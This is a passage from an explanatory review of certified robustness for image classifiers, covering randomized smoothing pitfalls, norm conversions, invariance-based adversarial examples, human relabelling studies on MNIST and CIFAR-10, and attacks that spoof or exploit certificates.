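In *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) found this error in the released code for the AuditVotes method. On its CIFAR-10 model, the faulty calculation gave 60.07% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. A valid calculation for the same classifier and noisy copies gave 32.02%. Ordinary smoothing, which discards no copies, gave 39.17%, so the filter lowered certified accuracy.

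The researchers also searched for label changes around 128 images they had chosen without looking at the model's output. For 12 images, they confirmed that the filtered classifier changed its label inside the stated radius. The search did not determine whether the other 116 certificates are true.

### Converting ℓ2 radii into ℓ∞ radii

Smoothing with Gaussian noise certifies ℓ2 balls, while most of the certified accuracies for MNIST and CIFAR-10 given earlier are for ℓ∞ balls. If every one of d pixel values changes by ε, the ℓ2 distance is ε√d. An ℓ2 certificate of radius R therefore guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only

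R/√d

For CIFAR-10, d is 3,072 and √d is 55.4. An ℓ2 radius of 0.25 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of 1.15/255, just over one colour level. The radius of 1.16 in the worked example guarantees 5.35/255. Covering the usual ℓ∞ radii of 2/255 and 8/255 takes ℓ2 radii of 0.43 and 1.74 respectively. For MNIST, √d is 28, so the usual ℓ∞ radii of 0.1 and 0.3 require ℓ2 radii of 2.8 and 8.4.

The conversion from ℓ∞ to ℓ2 is just as unfavourable, so neither kind of certificate is stronger in general. An ℓ∞ certificate at 8/255 guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only 0.031, because a larger ℓ2 perturbation could change a single pixel value by more than 8/255.

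### Why average certified radius is a poor summary

Smoothing gives each image its own radius, so many papers summarise a classifier by its average certified radius. Images that the classifier mislabels or cannot certify count as zero. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 13 papers on smoothing from major conferences. Ten of them customised their models and claimed a state-of-the-art result, seven of them based on this average alone.

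Improvements on easy images raise the average certified radius far more than improvements on hard ones, because Φ⁻¹ rises steeply near 1. With the usual 100,000 samples, raising an image's vote share from 99% to 99.9% adds about 0.7σ to its radius, as much as raising another image's share from zero to 76%. Raising a share from 10% to 49% adds nothing, because the image still has no certificate.

A classifier that ignores the image and always gives the same label has a vote share of 100% on every image. Sun and colleagues proved that its average radius can be made arbitrarily large by taking enough samples. They compared this constant classifier with one that gets 90% of the votes right on every image, using a test set with two equally common classes. With σ = 1, the ranking depended on the number of samples, although the classifiers stayed the same. The constant classifier's average radius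 was larger with 50 samples (0.565 to 0.544), smaller with 100 (0.750 to 0.756) and larger again with 200 (0.913 to 0.909).

This extreme case matters less on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. At σ = 1 and with 100,000 samples, a constant classifier would have an average certified radius of only about 0.38, compared with 0.534 for ordinary training on noisy images. The bias toward easy images is a more serious problem. Sun and colleagues tested it by training networks to exploit it. They made three changes to ordinary training on noisy images. After an initial period, they discarded the training images with low vote shares. They then showed the network the easiest images more often and searched for noise that would still fool it on those images.

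These changes gave the highest average radius of the seven methods compared on CIFAR-10 at each of three noise levels. The table shows certified accuracy at several ℓ2 radii for σ = 0.5. CAT-RS had the highest average radius of the earlier methods.

| Training method | Average radius | Clean accuracy | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy images only | 0.562 | 68.7% | 57.6% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 4.8% |
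| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3% | 56.8% | 50.5% | 38.5% | 20.6% |
| Sun and colleagues | 0.760 | 59.3% | 54.8% | 49.6% | 38.9% | 23.0% |

The method with the best average had the lowest clean accuracy of the three, more than nine points below ordinary training on noisy images. Its gains at large radii are real, but the average does not show the loss on harder images that came with them. Sun and colleagues accept that the field has made progress, but they recommend reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius instead of the average, or the full distribution of vote shares if the number of samples varies.

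Researchers still use the average certified radius. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 2.886 on MNIST at σ = 1. No classifier could score above 3.2 with the 10,000 noise samples the paper used.

### Recent results on CIFAR-10

Hedayatnia and colleagues also give certified accuracy at each radius. Their method puts a diffusion model, an image generator that has learned to remove noise, in front of the classifier. The diffusion model's mistakes can mislead the classifier, so the researchers searched for noise that causes harmful mistakes and trained the classifier on the resulting images. Every method in the table uses a 110-layer classifier, so larger networks may do better. The second row converts each ℓ2 radius to an ℓ∞ radius.

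| | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed ℓ∞ radius | 1.15/255 | 2.30/255 | 3.45/255 | 4.60/255 |
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 61.0% | 43.0% | 32.0% | 22.0% |
| SmoothAdv, 2019 | 74.9% | 63.4% | 51.9% | 39.6% |
| Earlier diffusion method, fine-tuned | 69.6% | 57.0% | 48.8% | 42.8% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | 69.6% | 62.8% | 54.6% | 46.6% |

SmoothAdv, which trains on adversarial examples for the smoothed classifier, leads at the two smaller radii. The new method leads at the larger ones, but its 2.7-point lead at 0.75 is uncertain because Hedayatnia and colleagues tested only 500 images, which gives a standard error of about two points. They also took the competing figures from earlier papers, including 63.4% for SmoothAdv at a radius of 0.5. Sun and colleagues ran the methods themselves and got at most 57.0% at that radius.

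When its ℓ2 certificates are converted to ℓ∞, smoothing is competitive at a radius of 2/255 but not at 8/255. An ℓ2 radius of 0.5 covers 2/255, where the published 63.4% for SmoothAdv is close to AD-CERT's 65.08%. For 8/255, the nearest ℓ2 radius that Sun and colleagues tested is 1.75, where the best certified accuracy was 23.1%. AD-CERT certifies 35.84% at 8/255 and SortNet 40.39%. The converted figures are lower bounds for smoothing, because a smoothed classifier may resist ℓ∞ changes that its ℓ2 certificate doesn't cover.

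## Can a certificate be true and the classifier still be wrong?

A certificate proves that a classifier gives the same label throughout a perturbation ball. This is correct only if the right label is also the same throughout the ball. If the ball around a handwritten 3 contains an image that people would read as an 8, a true certificate for the label "3" guarantees that the classifier gets that image wrong.

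In the extreme case, a classifier labels every image "3", and every certificate for it is true at any radius. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) uses this example to separate two kinds of failure. Certificates rule out excessive sensitivity, where the label changes although the content of the image stays the same, but they don't rule out excessive invariance, where the classifier keeps the same label when the content changes.

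### Invariance-based adversarial examples

Write f(x) for the classifier's label and O(x) for the label that people would give, with O(x) = "none" if they could not recognise any class. An ordinary adversarial example changes f, on the assumption that O stays the same. An invariance-based adversarial example does the reverse. For an image x that the classifier labels correctly, it is an image x* in the ball with

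f(x*) = f(x), although O(x*) is a different class from O(x)

The smallest class-changing perturbation, ε*(x), is the distance from x to the nearest image that people would put in another class:

ε*(x) = min{ ‖Δ‖ : O(x + Δ) is a class other than O(x) }

This distance depends on human judgement and the norm, but not on any classifier. If ε is smaller than ε*(x), a certificate for the correct label means the classifier is right about every recognisable image in the ball. If ε is at least ε*(x), the same certificate proves the classifier is wrong about at least one of those images.

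A verifier never uses O, so it can't distinguish these cases. Certified accuracy can't either, because it assumes the original image's dataset label is correct for the whole ball.

The thresholding defence on MNIST, which rounds every pixel to black or white, makes such examples easy to construct. An attacker can add the missing strokes of a 4 to a 1 in grey just below the 0.5 cut-off. A person sees a 4, but rounding turns the new strokes black, so the network receives the same input as before and labels it "1". Jacobsen and colleagues show such pairs.

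They also constructed a classifier that labels nearly 100% of test points correctly and still fails in both ways. Its task is to tell whether a point with 500 coordinates lies on a sphere of radius 1 or on one of radius 1.3 with the same centre. The classifier measures the distance from the centre but ignores ten of the coordinates, so an attacker can move any point from the inner sphere to the outer one by changing only those ten, and the label stays "inner". Ordinary attacks, which keep the point on its original sphere, fail on the inner sphere but are the only ones that succeed on the outer sphere.

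### Forty people relabel MNIST digits

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for class-changing perturbations inside the balls that MNIST researchers use. Their automated search in the ℓ∞ norm works as follows:

1. Choose a different digit as the target. For a 1, the target is always a 7 or a 4.
2. Take the training images of the target digit and make altered copies, with rotations of up to 20 degrees, shifts of up to 6 pixels, shears of up to 20% and changes in size of up to 50%. People should still read these copies as the same digit.
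3. Pick the copy that is closest to the original image.
4. Move every pixel of the original towards that copy, by at most ε.

The search doesn't use a classifier, so the same images can test any network. The researchers applied it to 100 random test images at ε = 0.3 and ε = 0.4. One of them also edited 50 random test images by hand, using a program that kept every pixel within the limit.

Forty people then classified 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. The researchers counted a label as changed if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new one.

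| Images | Human label changed |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0% |
| Automated, ε = 0.3 | 21% |
| Edited by hand, ε = 0.3 | 26% |
| Automated, ε = 0.4 | 37% |
| Edited by hand, ε = 0.4 | 88% |

Everyone agreed on the label for 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, and over 90% agreed on the other two. At 0.3, the person editing by hand did little better than the automated search. At 0.4, the search missed most of the possible class changes, so its figures are best read as minimums.

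The 21% figure may be slightly too high. The 2019 paper appears to describe the same study. It gives 21% in a table, but the text reports that people agreed on a new label for 14 of the 100 images. The higher figure may count every image whose most common label changed, even if fewer than 70% of people chose the new one.

### A certified network on the relabelled images

One of the networks in this test came from *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the CROWN-IBP training method. The paper reported a certified accuracy of 87.94% on MNIST at ε = 0.4, compared with a previous best of 84.99%.

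Tramèr and colleagues ran one of these certified networks on all 100 automated examples at ε = 0.4. It gave 96 of them the dataset's label for the original digit, which is consistent with its certificates. But its labels matched the human labels on only 63% of the examples (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the 50 images edited by hand, its labels matched on 12%, little better than guessing among ten digits.

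Both figures follow almost directly from how often people changed their labels. A network that never changed its label would agree with people only on the images where they kept theirs, which were 63 of the 100 automated images and 6 of the 50 edited ones.

The researchers made these images to change how people read them, so neither figure measures accuracy on the MNIST test set. The network still labels about 98% of unaltered test digits correctly, and the certificates are true. But the result shows that 87% certified accuracy at this radius doesn't mean the network is right about 87% of digits however an attacker alters them within the limit.

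The originals of the hand-edited images were a random sample, so they can be used to estimate a share for the whole test set. For 44 of the 50, or 88%, ε*(x) is at most 0.4. If the same is true of 88% of all test digits, and 87.94% have a certificate for the correct label, then at least 76% are in both groups (88 + 88 − 100). So for about three quarters of the test set, the certificate proves that the network is wrong somewhere in the ball. Because the sample has only 50 images, this share could be off by about ten percentage points.

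The same calculation applies to ε = 0.3, one of the two usual radii on MNIST. The best certified accuracies there are about 94%, and at least 21% of digits have a class-changing perturbation, so at least 15% of the test set is in both groups. With the lower count of 14, that share is at least 8%. Differences of a few tenths of a point between training methods at this radius are much smaller than the share of certificates that guarantee an error.

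### Does robust training make the problem worse?

Any classifier, even an undefended one, can miss a change of class, so Tramèr and colleagues compared several networks on the automatically generated examples that had changed the human label. The table also shows accuracy under ordinary attacks at ε = 0.3, measured against the dataset's labels. Binary-ABS is a defence that compares the image with a learned model of each digit.

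| Network | Under attack, ε = 0.3 | Agrees with people, ε = 0.3 | Agrees with people, ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0% | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarially trained at 0.3 | 92% | 0% | 16% |
| Binary-ABS | 77% | 0% | 8% |

The robust networks did worse, but the column for ε = 0.3 is based on only about 20 images, so 33% is about seven of them. In the 2019 paper, the undefended network also got none of these images right.

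A series of networks adversarially trained at radii from 0 to 0.4 gives better evidence. The larger the training radius, the less often the network agreed with people. Even networks trained at radii below 0.1 agreed less often than an undefended one. This suggests that training a network to ignore small changes also makes it less responsive to larger ones that matter. It does not mean that a certificate at 0.1 guarantees an error, because the test images were changed by 0.3 or more and so lay outside that radius.

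*On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (Rauter, Nocker and colleagues, 2023) found the same trade-off. Adversarial training raised an MNIST network's accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.3 from 0% to 88.9%, but the network's agreement with people on 100 hand-edited images from Tramèr's group fell from 80.0% to 57.9%.

They then included 500 invariance-based examples in every round of adversarial training. The resulting network reached 79.0% accuracy under PGD and 71.0% agreement with people, a compromise between the two earlier networks. Ten people first had to label the 500 examples because the search algorithm's labels were unreliable. When the researchers retrained an ordinary network on the algorithm's labels, its clean accuracy fell from 99.9% to 7.9%.

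### Why a better distance is hard to build

One response is to look for a distance that matches human judgement better than the ℓ∞ norm does. Tramèr and colleagues define a distance as aligned with people's labels if every image of the same class as x is closer to x than any image of another class. The ℓ∞ norm is far from aligned. Shifting a 3 sideways by one pixel turns some black pixels white, so the shifted image is at a distance close to 1 from the original, even though it still shows a 3. The editor who worked by hand could usually turn a digit into a different one within a distance of 0.4.

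No single radius solves this. A radius below 0.4 leaves out the shifted 3, so a certified classifier may still mislabel it, while a radius close to 1 includes the shifted 3 but also many images of other digits.

They proved that building an aligned distance is as hard as building a perfect classifier. Someone with an aligned distance can store one image of each class and give any new image the class of the closest stored image. By definition, the stored image of the right class is always the closest, so this rule never makes a mistake. Conversely, anyone with a perfect classifier can build an aligned distance by setting the distance between two images to 0 if they have the same label and 1 if they have different labels.

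The proof rules out the shortcut of first finding the right distance and then using it to make classification robust. But alignment is a very strong requirement, because it must hold for every image of a class, however unusual. A certificate is harmless under a much weaker condition, that its radius is below ε*(x). The ℓ∞ norm can meet this condition for small radii even though it is a poor measure of similarity. The proof therefore shows that robustness in such a norm can't be all there is to robustness, but not that every certificate in that norm is misleading.

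### Features that are too robust

It may seem strange that a network can learn to keep its label through changes of class and still score about 98% on unaltered digits. Tramèr and colleagues explain this with an artificial task that has two classes, +1 and −1. Two of the inputs matter here:

- x₁ is half the true class, so it is +0.5 or −0.5. People's labels depend only on its sign.
- x₂ is +1 or −1. In the world at large it hardly depends on the class and matches it, say, 50.5% of the time.

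People who compile a dataset tend to leave out odd cases. Suppose that in the resulting dataset x₂ matches the class 99% of the time. A classifier that uses only the sign of x₂ then has 99% accuracy, and it keeps that accuracy under any ℓ∞ change of up to 0.99, because such a change can't turn +1 into a negative number. A verifier could certify every input at that radius.

But an attacker can reverse the sign of x₁, and with it the true class, with a change of only slightly more than 0.5. The classifier's label stays the same, so the attacker can make it wrong on every input it had labelled correctly. x₂ predicts the class only because the two are correlated in the unperturbed data, and reversing x₂ takes a larger change than reversing the class.

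MNIST has features like this because its makers centred and straightened the digits, and nearly all the pixels are black or white. Tramèr and colleagues give the number of pixels brighter than 0.5 as an example. This count should be a poor clue to whether a digit is an 8, but in MNIST it is a fairly good one, and changing each pixel by up to 0.4 hardly affects it. A faint grey stroke that turns a 3 into an 8 never appears in the training data, so training does not penalise a network for ignoring it.

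The explanation suggests that training a network on digits in many positions and at many angles could make it rely less on features that depend on tidy placement. The researchers tested this by changing the attack used in adversarial training. For each image, the new attack tried ten random combinations of a small rotation and a small shift, ran 40 steps of PGD on each result, and kept the most damaging one.

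At larger ε, high robust accuracy was harder to reach with the rotations and shifts than without them. This fits the explanation that part of the earlier robustness came from the tidy placement. The new networks also agreed with people more often on the examples that had changed human labels at ε = 0.4. But those trained at large radii still agreed with people less often than an undefended network did, so data augmentation only partly solves the problem.

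### Distances between classes

We can't infer much about the smaller usual MNIST radius, 0.1, or about CIFAR-10 from class-changing perturbations at 0.3 and 0.4. One way to judge these cases is to measure how far apart the classes are. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) computed the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image with a different label. The table shows the smallest distances they found.

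| Dataset | Usual radii | From a training image | From a test image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 and 0.3 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 and 8/255 | 0.212 (54/255) | 0.220 (56/255) |

*How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) gives 0.88 for MNIST and 0.27 for CIFAR-10. Those measurements used only 10,000 images from each dataset, and a smaller sample is likely to contain fewer close pairs.

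Two balls of radius ε cannot overlap if their centres are more than 2ε apart. Images from different classes are farther apart than this at all the usual radii, where 2ε is at most 0.6 for MNIST and 16/255 for CIFAR-10. At an MNIST radius of 0.4, however, the balls around the closest two training digits from different classes overlap, so no classifier can assign each digit's dataset label throughout its ball.

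Yang and colleagues also proved that a classifier can be both accurate and robust when the classes are separated. Suppose that images of different classes are always at least 2r apart, and that a classifier gives each point the label of the nearest image. A point less than r from a cat is more than r from every dog, so it keeps the label "cat". Building this classifier would require every image that could occur, and the researchers acknowledge that their measurements cover only the images in the datasets.

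For the same reason, the distances don't give ε*(x), which depends on every image that people could recognise. No MNIST test digit is within 0.8 of a training digit from another class, yet changes of 0.4 were enough to turn most of the hand-edited digits into other digits. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) explains why the ℓ∞ distance between two dataset images is a poor guide. The distance is nearly always close to 1, because one very different pixel is enough to make it that large.

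The distances between images of different classes suggest an upper limit on safe radii. Suppose one image gradually fades into another at distance D, and people switch directly from seeing the first class to seeing the second. The switch is at most D/2 from one of the two images, so a ball of radius D/2 around that image is too large. For the closest pair in CIFAR-10, D/2 is about 27/255.

Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier studies that suggest similar values. In one, changes of 25/255 reliably misled people about CIFAR-10 images. In another, changes of 32/255 could blend one class into another, although some researchers have tried to train networks to be robust at that radius. The usual radius of 8/255 is about a third of 25/255, but these figures don't establish that it is safe for every image.

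### How people read attacked CIFAR-10 images

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tested how well people classify images attacked with perturbations of up to 8/255. Their network was about 74% accurate under AutoAttack, and they used the 2,629 attacked test images that it misclassified. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 each chose a class for every image and rated their confidence.

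The researchers called an attacked image valid if at least two of the four people labelled it correctly, or if one did with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, or 7.3% of the test set. Most of these showed no clear object. For 39% of the invalid images, or about 284, most of the people chose the same wrong label as the network. In one example, an attacked image of a horse looked like a dog.

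For those 284 images, ε*(x) appears to be at most 8/255, so a certificate for the original label at that radius would guarantee an error. The real number of such images could be higher, because AutoAttack is designed to fool a network, not people. The study does not show how many of the 284 a verifier would certify on any network. The best networks have certificates at this radius for only 35% to 40% of test images, and these may well be the clearest pictures. If so, few certificates would be affected.

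The result also means that a classifier that agreed with people on every attacked image would score below 100%, because the benchmark would count "dog" as the wrong answer for the altered horse. Assuming that people would correctly label every attacked image that the network got right, Bartoldson and colleagues estimate average human accuracy at 90.46%. When they excluded the invalid images, the estimate rose to 96.46%, and the network's score rose from 73.71% to 79.49%.

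This was a small study by people who knew the dataset well. An average of 90.46% implies that people labelled about 64% of the 2,629 attacked images correctly, and they did about 25 points better on the unaltered versions. They still mislabelled roughly one in ten unaltered images, so some were hard to recognise even before the attack, and the attack did not cause all the human errors.

Later evidence that 8/255 can change what people see is anecdotal. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) describes a lecture audience who were given two altered pictures and a short list of classes. Like the network, the audience took a house for a road and the sea for a mountain. The note also shows why a visible change of class is a reason to check the radius. An earlier attack on the same defence had made changes of up to 160/255,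 because each of its 20 rounds measured the limit from the previous round's result instead of from the original image.

People can notice that an image has been altered without changing their mind about what it shows. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports trials in which participants identified more than 80% of altered images as altered at a radius of 8/255 and most of them at 4/255, but did poorly at smaller radii. Changes of 8/255 are therefore often visible, although researchers commonly call them imperceptible.

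*Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) gives a more pessimistic estimate, arguing that uncertainty about the right label near class boundaries limits certified accuracy. It estimates that up to 32.7% error is unavoidable on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, so no classifier could exceed 67.3%. That limit looks too low, because Bartoldson's network kept 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, and robustness at 8/255 implies robustness at 2/255. Both figures can be right only if AutoAttack missed adversarial examples for more than 6% of the test images.

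Robust classifiers also differ from people on images that are not slightly altered dataset pictures. Reznik and Sipper (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which pairs of robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed. Sixty people then chose between two categories for the pictures. All four classifiers predicted these choices better than chance, but less well than the majority view of the other participants did. The researchers found the same pattern in 17 other robust classifiers.

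### Choosing the radius

Jacobsen and colleagues advise researchers to choose radii carefully and note that one radius may not suit a whole dataset, because some pairs of digits are easier to turn into each other than others. A radius that is safe for a 0 may be too large for a 1 that a faint stroke would turn into a 7. Setting a separate radius for each image would require an estimate of ε*(x). Automatic labels were unreliable in Rauter's study, so making that estimate would probably still take human judgement.

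For the smaller usual radii, indirect evidence suggests that a perturbation rarely changes an image's true class. At ε = 0.1 on MNIST, a stroke added to a black background can be at most one tenth as bright as white, so it is unlikely to turn a clear digit into another. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, people rarely notice the change. Neither Tramèr's nor Bartoldson's group asked people to classify images at these radii, and an image that was already ambiguous could still change class.

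## What does a certificate leave open to an attacker?

A certificate covers the ball around the image that the verifier receives. Researchers measure certified accuracy on test images that they know are unaltered. Once a classifier is in use, an attacker may change an image before it reaches the verifier, which then certifies the ball around the altered version.

Suppose an attacker changes an image x₀ into x, and a sound verifier certifies x at radius ε. If the change is at most ε, then x₀ lies in the certified ball around x and has the same label as x, so the attack achieved nothing. If the change is larger than ε, the certificate gives no information about the label of x₀.

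In the two-pixel network used earlier to compare verifiers, an attacker can change an image's label and the altered image will still have a true certificate, with a larger radius than the original's. The network's label for the image (0.6, 0.4) is robust at any radius below 0.15. If an attacker darkens the second pixel to 0.05, the margin falls from 0.3 to −0.4 and the label changes. The new label holds until the second pixel rises to 0.25, so the altered image is robust at any radius below 0.20.

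If two inputs x₀ and x have different labels and are both certified at radius ε, they must be more than 2ε apart, because otherwise the point halfway between them would lie in both certified balls and need both labels. At ε = 8/255, an attacker moving from x₀ to x therefore has to change at least one pixel value by more than 16/255. Many changes of that size leave a picture easy to recognise.

### Spoofed certificates

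In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) searched for changes that leave an image looking natural but give it a wrong label with a large certified radius. Most attacks limit the norm of the change. Their Shadow Attack allows a large norm and instead penalises what people tend to notice: abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, a large average shift in any colour channel, and changes that differ between red, green and blue. The result looks like soft shading across the image. They call the certificates "spoofed", although each one is true of the altered image.

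The first attack targeted randomized smoothing, which labels an image by majority vote over noisy copies of it. The attack produced a wrong label for every validation image on which the classifier had not abstained. When limited to making pixels lighter or darker, without changing their colour balance, it still succeeded on 98.5%. The table compares the average certified ℓ2 radii of genuine and altered images.

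| Dataset | Noise σ | Genuine images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10 the altered images had a larger average radius than the genuine ones at every noise level, so a user who put more trust in larger radii would, on average, have trusted the altered images more. On ImageNet this was true only at the lowest noise level, and the difference was very small. But to save computation, the researchers tried only ten of the 999 possible wrong classes for each ImageNet photograph, and a fuller search might have found larger radii. SmoothAdv, which adds adversarial training to smoothing, increased the radii of genuine CIFAR-10 images, but the altered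 images still had a larger average radius, 0.65 compared with 0.60 at σ = 0.5.

Ghiasi and colleagues also attacked 34 CIFAR-10 networks trained with CROWN-IBP, a certified-training method that combines interval and CROWN bounds. The certificates for these networks use a fixed ℓ∞ radius, so each image is either certified at that radius or not.

| Radius | Networks | Genuine images with the right label and a certificate | Altered images with a wrong label and a certificate |
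|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 9 small | 42% | 46% |
| 2/255 | 8 large | 46% | 50% |
| 8/255 | 9 small | 28% | 33% |
| 8/255 | 8 large | 29% | 33% |

The figures are averages over the networks in each row. (The paper's text gives a success rate of roughly 15% at 2/255, which does not match its table.) At 8/255, a system that accepted only certified labels would have accepted a wrong label for about a third of the attacked images. The evidence that the altered images look natural is weaker, because it consists of sample pictures rather than a test with viewers.

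### Ghost certificates

The Shadow Attack alters the whole image. *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates* (Vo, Haq and colleagues, AAAI 2026) investigates whether a smaller, less visible change would be enough. Its attack, GhostCert, alters only the regions that matter most to the classifier's decision, and follows the outlines of objects so that the edges of the altered area are harder to see.

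They tested it on ImageNet against three versions of randomized smoothing: a single network, an ensemble of three networks, and DensePure, which removes noise with a diffusion model before classifying. For each version and noise level, they used 100 photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly and certified.

For one photograph with a genuine certified radius of 0.40, the Shadow Attack made an ℓ2 change of 13.28 and obtained a wrong label with a radius of 1.14. GhostCert obtained a radius of 1.23 with a change of 4. Against the ensemble at σ = 0.25, GhostCert produced a wrong label for nearly all the photographs, and the Shadow Attack did so for about 40%. When the attack had to produce a particular wrong label, GhostCert succeeded on over 80% of the photographs and the Shadow Attack on just over 20%.

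Against the single network at σ = 0.5 and 1.0, the spoofed radii came close to the genuine ones or exceeded them, but against the ensemble at σ = 1.0 they were smaller. DensePure resisted best, but at σ = 0.25 GhostCert still succeeded on between 30% and 100% of photographs, depending on how large a change was allowed.

In a user study, people chose GhostCert's pictures as more natural than the Shadow Attack's 58% to 74% of the time. This shows that GhostCert's changes are less conspicuous, but not that people fail to notice them, because both pictures in each comparison were altered.

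These results may not carry over to CIFAR-10, which Vo and colleagues did not test. An ℓ2 change of 4, spread evenly, alters each of the 150,528 values in an ImageNet photograph by only 2.6/255, but each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by about 18/255. Changes that exceed the certified radius are therefore much easier to hide in a large photograph.

### Certificates as a guide for attackers

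A certificate can also help an attacker search. *Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that uses the certified radius at every point it visits. While the label is still correct, it cannot change within the radius, so the attack can skip that distance. Once the label is wrong, the attack can move back towards the original image by up to the radius and keep the wrong label, so the final perturbation is smaller.

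The researchers tested this on smoothed classifiers and counted only altered images that were themselves certified. The table gives the median ℓ2 size of the successful changes and how far they typically exceeded the original image's certified radius.

| Dataset | Noise σ | Median size, guided | Median size, PGD | Beyond the radius, guided | Beyond the radius, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.5 | 2.02 | 2.17 | 82% | 96% |
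| MNIST | 1.0 | 2.23 | 2.62 | 90% | 123% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 56% | 72% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 1.26 | 1.46 | 56% | 77% |

The attack guided by certificates found changes 7% to 15% smaller than PGD's. On CIFAR-10 it was also faster, taking 0.5 to 0.9 seconds per image compared with about 2.2 for PGD. The advantage looks larger on ImageNet, where the median change at σ = 0.5 was 1.14 compared with 2.05 for PGD, but the guided attack succeeded on 63% of images and PGD on 82%. The medians cover only successful attacks, so the guided attack's median may exclude harder images. A smaller experiment on an MNIST network certified with interval bounds also favoured the guided attack.

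None of these adversarial examples lies inside a certified ball, so the certificates remain true. The attack is also useful because it gives an upper limit on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, while the certificate gives a lower limit. For a typical CIFAR-10 image, the true distance is between the certified radius and about 1.56 times that radius.

Cullen and colleagues advise model owners to keep certificates confidential. Withholding only the radius would not be enough, because anyone who knows the vote shares and the noise level can recompute it, and the attack still outperforms competing attacks when the attacker can only estimate the noise level. They therefore recommend releasing only the label. This would hinder outsiders, but attackers who have the network can compute the certificates themselves. It would also prevent users from taking the certificates into account.

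### Can a certificate reveal an attack?

In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) conclude from these attacks that a certificate doesn't show whether an image is genuine and correctly labelled or altered and wrongly labelled. A small radius might serve as a warning, because adversarial examples tend to lie near a boundary between classes, but they stress that this is a rule of thumb with no theory behind it. The rule fails in the CIFAR-10 results of Ghiasi's group.

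They also argue that the only reliable signal is a missing certificate. Even this signal is weak on CIFAR-10. Jiang, Cheung and Singh (2024), in *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training*, tested a network that labelled 51.8% of unaltered images correctly, but only 36.3% both correctly and with a certificate at 8/255. Treating every missing certificate as a sign of attack would therefore give a false alarm on at least 15.5% of the unaltered images.

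The position paper also warns that the word "guarantee" may persuade owners to drop other protections, turning certificates into what it calls "security theater". It compares certificates to privacy guarantees, which companies can turn into advertising, and calls for studies of how users understand certificates. The paper's logical point about altered images is sound, but how often certificates mislead owners in practice is an open question. Its suggestion to report a radius with some context would help in any case, because a radius of 2 means little to a user who does not know whether images of other classes lie within that distance.

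### Other norms

An attacker can also leave the certified ball by making a kind of change that its norm measures as large. Cullen and colleagues give a general rule for converting between norms. For images with d values, an ℓp certificate of radius r guarantees an ℓq radius of only

r · min(1, d^(1/q − 1/p))

where 1/∞ counts as 0. The rule reproduces the conversions between ℓ2 and ℓ∞ given earlier.

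A network may be more robust in another norm than this conversion guarantees, so Jiang and colleagues ran verifiers for each norm directly. They used radii of 0.3 (ℓ∞), 1.0 (ℓ2) and 2.0 (ℓ1) on MNIST, and 8/255, 0.5 and 1.0 on CIFAR-10. The ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of the changes to all pixel values. The last column counts images certified in all three norms.

| Dataset | Trained for | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | All three |
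|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ℓ∞ | 98.7% | 92.1% | 69.6% | 38.9% | 38.5% |
| MNIST | ℓ2 | 99.4% | 0.0% | 94.5% | 94.7% | 0.0% |
| MNIST | ℓ∞ and ℓ2 | 98.0% | 89.4% | 85.9% | 71.5% | 70.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 51.8% | 36.3% | 6.0% | 3.8% | 3.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | 78.6% | 0.0% | 56.5% | 75.8% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ and ℓ2 | 49.5% | 34.2% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 26.3% |

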